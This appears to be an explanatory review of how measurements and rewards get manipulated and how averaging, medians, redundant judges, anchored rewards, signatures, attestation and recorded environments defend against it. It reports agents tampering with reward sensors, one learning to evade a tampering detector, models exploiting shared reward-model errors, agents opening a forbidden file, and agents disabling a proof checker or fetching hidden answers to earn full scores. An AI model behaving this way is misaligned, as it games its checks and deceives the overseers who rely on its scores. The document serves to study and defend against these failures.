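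To find the most likely cases of manipulation, the researchers compared trading in each period's final ten seconds with trading in a typical ten seconds earlier in the same period. They flagged the tenth of periods with the highest ratio, 1,613 out of 16,073. When the contract gave one side at least a 90 percent chance with ten seconds left, the underdog won 1 percent of the time in unflagged periods and 34 percent of the time in flagged periods where the late trading favoured it.

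That difference is striking, but it is weak evidence of motive. A large enough order moves the price whatever the reason for it, so some of those upsets would have happened without manipulation. Dai and colleagues have good arguments against the most obvious innocent reason, hedging. A dealer who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But dealers accumulated this risk gradually, while the flagged buying and selling came in a burst at the end. And when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so the dealer has almost nothing to hedge.

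The estimate of who profited is weaker. Dai and colleagues classed an account as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million in the flagged periods and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged periods. Accounts chosen for their profits are bound to look profitable, and those that were just lucky in the flagged periods would also tend to break even elsewhere. Since one trader's gain is another's loss, removing the winners also guarantees that the remaining traders lost money as a group. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that luck could produce some of these profits. The $8.2 million is a rough estimate, and selecting accounts this way probably inflates it.

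### A longer bet or an averaged price

One of two contract changes that Dai and colleagues propose is a longer period between the opening and the close. In their model, a final push can change the result only if earlier buy and sell orders have nearly cancelled out. That becomes less likely as orders accumulate, because informed traders keep ordering in the direction of the true value. If 30 percent of orders come from informed traders, the chance that buys and sells exactly balance is about 46 percent after two orders, 15 percent after ten and 1 percent after fifty.

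Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract supports this. It used the same feed, but its settlements added only about 7 percent to the final imbalance on Binance, and no reversal followed. A lack of money at stake is unlikely to explain the small effect, because this was the most heavily traded contract of its type before the five-minute version arrived.

The other proposal is to settle on an average price instead of the price at one instant. If a push lasts for only part of the averaging window, then

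change in the average = size of the push × (length of the push ÷ length of the window).

If a contract settles on a 60-second average, raising the price by 6 basis points for the final ten seconds raises the settlement price by only 1 basis point. To raise the settlement price by the full 6, a manipulator has to move the price six times as far in those ten seconds or hold the 6-point increase for the whole minute.

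Polymarket tried this soon after the first version of the study appeared in June 2026 and Bloomberg reported on it. The five-minute contract settled on a 30-second average from August 7 and on a 60-second average from August 14. The table gives the underdog's success rate for about eleven weeks before the change and about eleven weeks after it. "With a push" means that the period was flagged and the late trading favoured the underdog.

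| Favourite's chance before settlement | Before, normal | Before, with a push | After, normal | After, with a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

(Dai and colleagues measured the favourite's chance ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one, when the averaging begins.)

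The difference in success rates in the bottom row is enough to turn a profitable attack into an unprofitable one. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts on the underdog at 10 cents each, for $1,000, and loses another $200 by buying Bitcoin at a slightly inflated price and selling it afterwards. At a success rate of 27.1 percent, the contracts pay $2,710 on average, for an average profit of $1,510. At 2.5 percent, they pay $250 on average, for an average loss of $950.

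Traders responded to the change as one would expect if their purpose had been manipulation. Before it, the final imbalance was about 3.3 times as large in undecided periods as in the others, and afterwards there was no detectable difference. This is better evidence of motive than the profits are, because it does not depend on picking out winners. The 921 accounts that met the profit test in the weeks before the change made $7.4 million in flagged periods, and only $8,000 in the weeks after it. But some decline in profits was likely under any rule, because accounts chosen for past profits include lucky ones and only 323 of the 921 were still trading.

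The flag also seems to catch a good deal of ordinary trading. It still picked out 6.2 percent of periods after the change, down from 10.3 percent before, even though the signs of manipulation had mostly gone. Dai and colleagues checked whether traders had adapted by spreading their push over the whole minute and found little evidence that they had.

### What averaging costs in freshness

An average includes old prices, so it responds slowly to real changes as well as false ones. When a price moves steadily, its average over a window lags by half the window's length. After a sudden jump, the average takes the entire window to catch up.

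This matters little for a bet, because the contract can define the result as an average. CME Group's hourly event contracts, for example, settle on a volume-weighted average over the final 30 seconds or the final minute. Averaging does change the bet slightly. Ten seconds before the close of a 60-second window, five sixths of the final figure is already fixed, so news that arrives then has as little effect as an attempt to push the price.

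A lending contract needs a current price for its collateral. Suppose it lends 75 percent of a token's average price over the past 30 minutes, and the token suddenly falls from $100 to $70. At first the average is still close to $100, so anyone can buy a token for $70, borrow almost $75 against it and never repay the loan. This stays profitable until the average drops to $93.33, which takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Averaging is meant to protect the contract against false prices, but here it lets an attacker profit without manipulating anything. A shorter window would end the opportunity sooner but make a false price cheaper to produce.

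The contract can avoid part of this trade-off by valuing collateral for new loans at the latest price or the average, whichever is lower. A brief upward push then has little effect because the average hardly moves, while a real fall lowers the valuation immediately. But if the same rule determined when to sell existing borrowers' collateral, a brief downward push could trigger unwarranted sales. Using the average alone for those sales would reduce that risk, but the contract would then be slow to sell collateral whose price was really falling.

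Averaging would also have reduced the Paris spikes. If a sensor reads 4°C too high for twelve minutes, the average for that hour rises by only 0.8°C. A contract that settled on the day's highest hourly average would be harder to cheat than one that settled on the highest single reading, but it would miss a real peak that lasted only a few minutes. Someone who could keep heating the sensor for an hour would still raise the average by the full 4°C.

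## Using several measurements instead of one

Anyone who wanted to falsify the Paris temperature only had to reach one thermometer. If the contracts had settled on the median of five thermometers, a cheat would have had to reach three.

### The median and the mean

Suppose five thermometers stand close together and correctly read 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.2°C. A cheating agent heats some of them to 40°C, starting with the one that has the lowest reading.

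| Thermometers heated to 40°C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0°C | 18.0°C |
| One | 22.4°C | 18.1°C |
| Two | 26.9°C | 18.2°C |
| Three | 31.3°C | 40.0°C |

If *f* of 2*f* + 1 readings are false, the median still lies between the lowest and highest correct readings, however absurd the false ones are. When the readings are sorted, the median and the *f* readings ranked above it make *f* + 1, so at least one of them must be correct. The same is true of the median and the *f* readings ranked below it.

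A single false reading can distort the mean. An agent can raise the mean of five thermometers by 4°C by making just one of them read 20°C too high. The median of a set of yes-or-no verdicts is the majority vote.

Two false readings still moved the median by 0.2°C, which can be enough to decide a bet when the true value is close to the threshold. Banks could similarly move LIBOR, a trimmed mean, by submitting figures that the calculation discarded.

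A median protects against bad readings only if all the readings measure the same quantity and fewer than half are wrong at the same time. If three thermometers stand on sunny tarmac and two in the shade, the median is a tarmac temperature, even if the contract meant the temperature in the shade. The second condition failed at Mango, whose price feed drew on three exchanges, because Eisenberg bought on all three.

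### Learning about one place from another

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a place only while it is there, so the robot in the shower never gets a reading that contradicts its short-circuited sensor. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward of one situation while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might receive a person's careful rating of standing in the shower. Each place where the robot can receive such ratings provides a separate measurement.

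In this version of the corrupt reward model, a corrupt state can falsify anything the agent observes from it. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can recover a state's true reward by observing it from one state certified as safe, or from more than 2*q* states. With more than 2*q* observations, at most *q* are wrong, so the majority agree on the true reward.

Suppose a house has two rooms, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room can be corrupt (*q* = 1). An ordinary robot reads 0 in A and 1 in B. Since one reading may be false, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. A robot with decoupled feedback reads both rewards from each room. If it reads 0 for A and 1 for B from both rooms, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other pair would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

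Two observations were enough here only because they agreed. If the robot had read 1 for room A while in A and 0 while in B, it would have needed a reading from a third room to decide between them. In the shower example, the shower's reward reads 1 from the shower but 0 from the kitchen and the hall, so the majority reading, 0, is correct.

With enough observations of this kind, the average regret of an agent that maximises true reward falls towards zero, whereas without them it could stay close to the worst possible. The agent in the proof explores at random, which makes the method impractical. For a house with 25 states and four actions, where the longest trip takes 8 steps on average, the proof's upper limit on the learning time is about 2 quadrillion steps. The assumption is also more plausible for faulty sensors than for faulty judgement. If the person rating the shower has a mistaken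 view of showers, the rating will be wrong in every room, so a majority vote will be wrong too.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a training method. The agent learns from approval, a rating that a supervisor gives an action after considering its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

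Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating. The table shows the average ratings for an agent that tampers half the time.

| Action rated | If the agent took the rated action | If the agent drew its action separately |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate draws, a rating of work is as likely to include the extra 10 points as a rating of tampering. Work therefore still rates 1 point higher, no matter how often the agent tampers. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it does not cover an agent that can persuade its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular.

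Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent had to collect apples. The simulation stored each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
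| A reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably hit the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval. An agent that tries to maximise only its next rating has no reason to look for blocks, and the approval agent without decoupling tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

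The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network already trained on the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People could not rate that many actions, and they would sometimes misjudge the long-term consequences.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Redundancy protects much less against common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent measurements wrong together. For example, a knock that tilts a bracket tilts every camera mounted on it.

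Suppose five sensors are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each sensor's failures come from a shared power supply, which makes all five wrong together 5 percent of the time. Each sensor is as reliable as before, but the majority is wrong 5.1 percent of the time. Adding more sensors on the same supply would not bring that below 5 percent.

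Some shared causes are harder to see than a shared power cable. Polymarket's Bitcoin feed used the median price from many exchanges, but traders linked those exchanges, so moving the price on the largest one could still move the median.

When errors are partly shared, a standard formula gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

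Here *n* is the number of measurements and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of *n* measurements has an error variance of σ² divided by the effective number. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

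9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

| Judges | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

Reducing the correlation between judges helps more than adding judges. Nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent votes at a correlation of 0.2, but no panel can reach that number at 0.391.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The panel beat its average member, which was right 67.5 percent of the time, so a panel is still useful to somebody who doesn't know which judge is best. But the best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two similar sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

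Choosing models from different companies did little to make the errors independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth just 1.93 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for everybody, or on which the annotators disagreed. But on questions where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favors people, because the calculation draws ten labels per question and assumes that the annotators' errors are related only through the question. The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make errors that are more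 or less correlated.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Shared errors become more damaging when an agent searches for high scores. In the first section's example, the highest of 100 scores overstated the chosen option's value by 2.51σ on average. Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors would cut that to 0.84σ. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, the overstatement would be 1.70σ, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it only to 1.57σ.

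Checking whether the judges agree does not reveal this shared error. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and contain something that adds 3 points to every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone can never separate quality from an error that all the judges share. Designers also need outside evidence or an assumption about the errors. They cannot treat a stronger judge as the truth, because that judge's own mistakes then look like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

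Reward models trained in similar ways share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five reward models and used each group's combined score as the reward for a language model. Groups whose members had separate initial training on general text worked better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both worked better than a single reward model. But neither kind of group stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all five members made. It wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy, and too long when the reward was for general quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this result, in which training on reward models with a shared bias converges on the policy that is optimal for their biased average.

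In an extreme case, some researchers have a model answer each question many times and reward the answers that match the majority. This can help on small sets of problems, but in one longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the reward rose. All the votes came from the same model, so once it favoured a wrong answer, training rewarded that answer. In another study they review, a formal proof checker tested the majority answer before the model earned a reward for it. This worked about as well as training with the correct answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 respectively.

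### Rewards for different things

Designers also combine rewards that measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is short. Unlike two thermometers side by side, these rewards can disagree when both are accurate, as they do when an answer is correct but long. Their median has no useful meaning, and adding them creates a new problem.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If it reasons at length, it is correct 60 percent of the time but never brief, so it averages 0.6 points. It averages about 1 point by guessing, because a guess is always brief, though almost never correct. Training therefore favours guessing, even though both rewards work as intended. Long reasoning would have to be correct nearly every time to earn as much as guessing.

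In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues proved that the easier reward takes over in a simple model of this situation, even if the policy initially prefers the harder one. They then trained language models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and a second reward. The second reward was for brevity in one setting and for any negative final answer in another. The latter was a deliberate flaw, since it matched the correct answer on only about 5 percent of problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

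| How training combined the rewards | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal average | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| The lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Anchored on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

Giving the second reward a small weight was unreliable. It worked for negative answers on this model, but on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B the share of problems solved fell to 4.0 percent. Part of the reason is that group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are brief. With a weight of 0.1, the brief answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages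 are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

If the model receives the lower of two rewards, one for correctness and one for brevity, an answer earns nothing unless it is both correct and brief. Long, correct solutions then go unrewarded, although they made up most of what the model could get right. The easiest way for the model to earn any reward is to make nine-token guesses that are occasionally correct.

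Li and colleagues address this by anchoring the combination on one trusted reward, so that the second reward counts only when the first is satisfied. In their experiments, a wrong answer scored 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer scored 0.5, and a correct brief answer scored 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, all score 0 and brevity has no effect. The anchored model solved slightly fewer problems than one trained on correctness alone, but its answers were 44 percent shorter.

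Designers who don't know which reward to trust can train the model briefly on each one separately and choose the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. The idea is that an easily exploited reward pulls the model towards behaviour it hardly ever showed before. This method chose the correctness reward in every setting tested, and required one extra training run of 300 steps per reward. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a small change in behaviour does not prove that a reward matches what the designers want. Using the chosen reward as an anchor also doesn't correct errors in that reward. If the correctness checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model would still be rewarded for such answers.

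### What caution costs

When several measurements of one thing disagree, a designer can average them, take the lowest, keep several possibilities open, or stop and ask. Suppose five checkers each reject 10 percent of good actions and accept 20 percent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Averaging their verdicts and accepting an action when the average is above one half is the same as a majority vote.

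| Rule | Good actions rejected | Bad actions accepted | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 20% | None |
| Average of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | None |
| Lowest of five | 41% | 0.03% | None |
| Stop unless all five agree | 0.001% | 0.03% | 41% of good, 67% of bad |

A bad action that fools all five checkers for the same reason passes under every one of these rules.

Averaging misses the fewest opportunities and raises no alarms. Its main drawback is the cost of the extra measurements, which can be high for reward models, since training five from scratch costs about five times as much as training one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs, such as attaching several small scoring components to one shared network. But sharing a network makes the components more likely to make the same errors, which reduces the protection that the extra models were supposed to provide.

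Taking the lowest score lets one mistaken checker veto a good action. It also requires all the scores to be on the same scale. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers learns only how much better one answer to a question is than another, so one model may happen to score every answer 3 points lower than the rest. The lowest score will then usually be that model's, and the other models will have little effect on the result. Eisenstein and colleagues adjusted their training to put the scores on a common scale and still found that the lowest score worked worse than the mean, the median, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

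Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, looked for a way to combine several possible rewards without ruling any of them out. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. An agent that adds the two rewards makes whichever food has the larger reward value. Their agent instead treats both rewards as possible and avoids steps that would make either food impossible. In a small simulated kitchen, the agent could turn flour into dough, and dough into toast or cake. The intended behaviour was to make the dough and then wait for more information.

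The agent misses reward while it waits, and sometimes it did nothing when it could safely have made the dough. A more cautious version also allowed that each source might be right about some foods and wrong about others. In one test it left the flour untouched, in case Alice really wanted pasta. The less cautious version gets more done, but it will follow both sources if they favour the same wrong thing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods only in this toy kitchen, and the calculations would take a lot of computing power in a realistic setting.

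Stopping when sources disagree can produce many false alarms. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the majority was right on about 430 of those. A person reviewing all 681 would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 would have passed because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Under this rule, an outsider who can disturb a single source could also halt the system at will.

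A stop rule that works well on past behaviour may fail once an agent trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering and end the episode. It caught all tampering by an agent that had never trained with it. They then trained a new agent with the detector and a penalty for suspected tampering. This agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

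## Proving where a measurement came from

Taking the median of five thermometers doesn't protect against an intruder who can rewrite all five readings on their way to the contract. Cryptography can, because it lets the recipient check which device produced a reading and whether anyone has changed it since. It does much less to stop a person or agent who can influence what the instrument measures.

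### Signatures, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A device signs a reading by combining it with a secret number called a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single digit of the reading makes the check fail, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for the changed reading.

Remote attestation adds evidence about the program that handled the data. Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operating system cannot alter. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a remote user can check such a program. The user sends a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an earlier answer as a new one. The hardware calculates a short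 fingerprint of the program's code and signs an answer containing the fingerprint and the nonce, using a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. The user then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For example, a company could prove that its private reward model scored an answer 0.8 without publishing the model. A cheat has only a negligible chance of producing a proof of a false statement that passes.

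### A valid signature on a false temperature

The earlier a device protects a reading, the fewer chances anyone has to change it first. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) proposes a chip that encrypts and authenticates each reading as it arrives from the sensor, before the device's ordinary software can access it, using keys that never leave the hardware. A recipient can then confirm a reading's origin even if it has passed through companies the recipient does not trust. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) has the same aim.

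A genuine thermometer held next to a heat source will still put a valid signature on a false temperature. If somebody did heat the Paris airport sensor, signing the readings would not have revealed it. Signature checks also miss ordinary faults. *ChainGuards* (2026) lists bias, drift and sensors stuck at one value among the common ones. Readings from the drawer sensor, which are 10 percent too high, would still have valid signatures.

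A sensor with signed software can still report false measurements. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of attacks on laser distance sensors, notes that manufacturers typically sign the main program but not the calibration tables, which also affect the output. Someone who edited a thermometer's unsigned table could add 4°C to every reading without invalidating any signature. If an attacker inserts malicious code before the manufacturer signs the program, the signature makes that code look legitimate.

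In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, got a genuine Nikon camera to sign a picture he had made with generative AI, which showed a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he wrote the picture into a file in Nikon's own format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The signature correctly identified the camera even though the camera had never photographed the scene.

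Signing camera images would help if a robot could replace the image file that determines its reward. It would not stop the simulated hand that learned to hover between an object and the camera, because the image would have a valid signature even though the view was misleading.

### Data from a website

Contracts and agents often read numbers from websites. Sites normally send their pages over TLS, the protocol behind the browser's padlock symbol. TLS assures the visitor that a page came from the site, but the visitor cannot prove this to anyone else, because once the connection is open, both ends authenticate their messages with the same secret keys. The visitor could invent a page and authenticate it with those keys, and a third party could not tell it from a real one.

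One solution, Town Crier, runs a program in a protected area of trusted hardware. The program fetches a web page and signs the data with a key that the computer's owner cannot access. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware.

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) lets a user prove that data came from a particular website without trusted hardware or any change to the site. When the connection opens, the user and an outside verifier each hold part of the authentication key, so the user cannot forge a page alone. Before the verifier releases its part, the user must commit to the site's response and cannot change it afterward. The user can then reveal part of the response or prove a statement about it in zero knowledge, such as that a share price was above $1,000. In tests over the internet, opening the connection took 2.85 seconds and sending a request took 2.52 seconds.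 Generating the zero-knowledge proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds.

A user might still quote a page out of context. If a weather page gives 24°C for yesterday and 19°C for today, revealing only "24°C" would be misleading. DECO therefore also has the user prove where in the response the quoted text appears.

DECO proves that a site sent the data, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the site itself is honest. If a weather service publishes a reading from a heated thermometer, DECO proves only that the service published it. The verifier must also be honest, because it could give the user its part of the key early. A blockchain contract cannot take part in the exchange, so it has to rely on outside verifiers, and it can require a majority of several verifiers to agree.

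### Attested processing

Attestation can show which program turned a reading into a reward, but it can't show that the program is correct. Moonwell's price was wrong even though anyone could confirm that its program on the blockchain ran as written.

Attestation also usually covers only the moment when the software starts. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out that an attacker may later exploit a flaw in the running program, and the earlier measurement cannot reveal the attack.

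The hardware can fail as well. In the *TEE.fail* attack, researchers intercepted the traffic between server processors and their memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations, even from machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can run a program outside the protected area and still pass the check. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so attested processing protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest operator.

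Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, apply a related idea to training. Their system keeps a signed record of each training step and links it to the previous record, so nobody can remove or change one unnoticed. It also repeats some steps at random to check that they produce the recorded result. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model at most 19 percent slower, whereas zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs are usually too slow to be practical. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the disguised program that signs the records. The system can show that a lab trained on the data it declared, but a run that faithfully followed corrupt rewards would also pass its checks.

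### Recording what an agent does

A language-model agent that runs commands can fake a test result. It can also break a rule in a way that leaves the final state unchanged. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) addresses both problems by calculating the reward from a record that the agent cannot write.

The agent works inside an isolated environment and can act only through recorded routes. A program called the harness runs the agent's commands. Another program answers the agent's requests to outside websites without forwarding them, and a filter blocks every other route out. If the task forbids certain files, a sensor reports each time anything opens one. A separate signer, on a network the agent cannot reach, signs each command and request before it takes effect. At the end, the harness adds the final state of the services the agent worked on to the record.

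An offline checker then verifies the signatures and tests each requirement separately. The reward is 1 if the agent met all of them and 0 otherwise, and anyone who has the record can recompute it. The checker ignores the agent's account of its work. It looks for the effects of forbidden actions rather than for particular commands, because an agent can reword a command without changing its effect.

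Before releasing a task, Ghosh requires every honest solution to score 1 and every scripted cheat to score 0. The public tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. Most of the cheats complete the task correctly but add one violation, so only the violation can explain the 0. This testing found holes in the checker. For example, one script hid a secret key by writing it backwards into a file, and at first it scored 1. Ghosh fixed the checker and kept the script as a permanent test. The checker would still miss a secret that an agent encrypted before sending it out.

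### Eleven searches that opened a forbidden file

In the main experiment, the agent had to replace a leaked billing key at a mock company. The instructions prohibited it from opening a file containing other services' passwords and keys. Ghosh ran three versions of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 on the task, then ran them again with a paragraph that restated the rule.

| Model | Opened the file, original instructions | Opened the file, rule restated | Met all requirements, original instructions | Met all requirements, rule restated |
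|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Sonnet | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All three | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

A check of the final state would have missed all 11 violations, because opening a file does not change it. The agents opened the file while searching the whole project for the leaked key, often as a last check that no copy remained. Some agents removed the file from the search results, but only after the search had opened it.

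The added paragraph named the files the agent could search and explained that hiding the output did not make a search acceptable. The overall drop from 11 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the separate numbers for Sonnet and Opus are too small to rule chance out. Ghosh could not determine whether the reminder's position or its clearer wording made the difference.

The wording probably mattered, since the agents that filtered their results seem to have understood "don't open" as "don't display". If so, some of the 11 violations were misunderstandings rather than shortcuts, and a reward of 0 would partly penalise an agent for checking its work. The record proves that a search opened the file, but the designers still have to decide what the penalty should be.

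The experiment is also better evidence for recording actions than for signing the records. The file sensor detected the violations, and an unsigned log that the agent could not alter would have shown the same 11. Signatures guard against tampering, but Ghosh does not report that any of the models tried to alter the record.

These results come from one task, with eight episodes for each model and version, and nobody trained an agent on the rewards. In 127 further episodes on eight tasks, Opus never took a shortcut that the checker rewarded, but only one of those tasks is public. An agent that trains against the checker might find rewarded shortcuts that did not appear in these episodes. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, offers businesses 18 more tasks under a commercial licence, so it has a financial interest in the method's success. An independent group could provide much stronger evidence by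 training an agent in these environments.

### A model of the path to the score

Ghosh tests each checker against known cheats. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, instead start with a formal model of how any agent's work turns into a score. The model follows an evaluation from set-up through the agent's work, the hand-over, the scoring and the release of results. They wrote it in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to check that no allowed sequence of events breaks any of six rules:

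- The agent must not see hidden answers.
- The agent must not change anything that belongs to the scorer.
- Only work that the task declares may reach the scorer.
- The reported score must come from the scorer.
- A crash must not count as a success.
- Logs and leftover files must not leak protected information or affect later runs.

An accepted answer must also mean what the designers intended, but the model only flags this as a question for review. The mathematical check covers only the model, so engineers still need evidence that the real system behaves like the model.

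In one case, the agent had to produce a machine-checked mathematical proof. It submitted a file that switched off an essential part of the proof checker, and a false proof earned full marks. Attestation would not have helped, because the genuine checker had run. In another case, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and submitted them in the right format. The file was correct and reached the scorer by the proper route, so it earned the same reward as an honest solution.

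Zheng and colleagues tested whether records from the evaluation system could distinguish an agent that cheated from one that only had the chance to. Their tool reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96 percent. Counting the 18 undecided runs as failures lowers its accuracy to 84 percent. It never certified a cheating run as clean. A language model given the agent's transcript but none of those records was right only 36 percent of the time. The full analysis uses language models to judge questions of meaning and costs $5 to $10 per run.

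A study of 314 cheating runs supports recording the whole episode, because the median first attempt to cheat came 60 percent of the way through, after a period of honest work.

Some of the most useful protection required no cryptography. Running the scorer in a separate environment closed the routes to cheating in 82 to 95 percent of the tasks where the first four rules could be broken. None of the six isolation methods Zheng and colleagues studied helped with crashes that count as successes, or with answers that pass but don't mean what the designers intended.

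### Proving which model gave a score

Sometimes the scorer belongs to another company. Suppose workers submit chatbot answers to a marketplace, a provider's reward model scores them, and the marketplace pays by score. The provider could save money by using a cheaper model, or return the score from someone else's request. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that attaches a proof to each score.

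The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each request, it computes the score and proves that every step of the calculation is correct and that the weights used match the commitment. The proof package includes identifiers for the request, the numerical settings and the checking program.

Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Repeating the multiplication the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

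C × *r* = A × (B × *r*).

This takes only 3 million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. Liao and colleagues use a more elaborate test of this kind that does not require giving the checker the full model.

The table shows average times on a machine with one A100 graphics processor, over one to five runs per row. The total includes the time spent computing the score.

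| Size of reward model | Length of text | Computing the score | Tying the proof to the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 tokens | 1.3 s | 37.9 s | 49.8 s |
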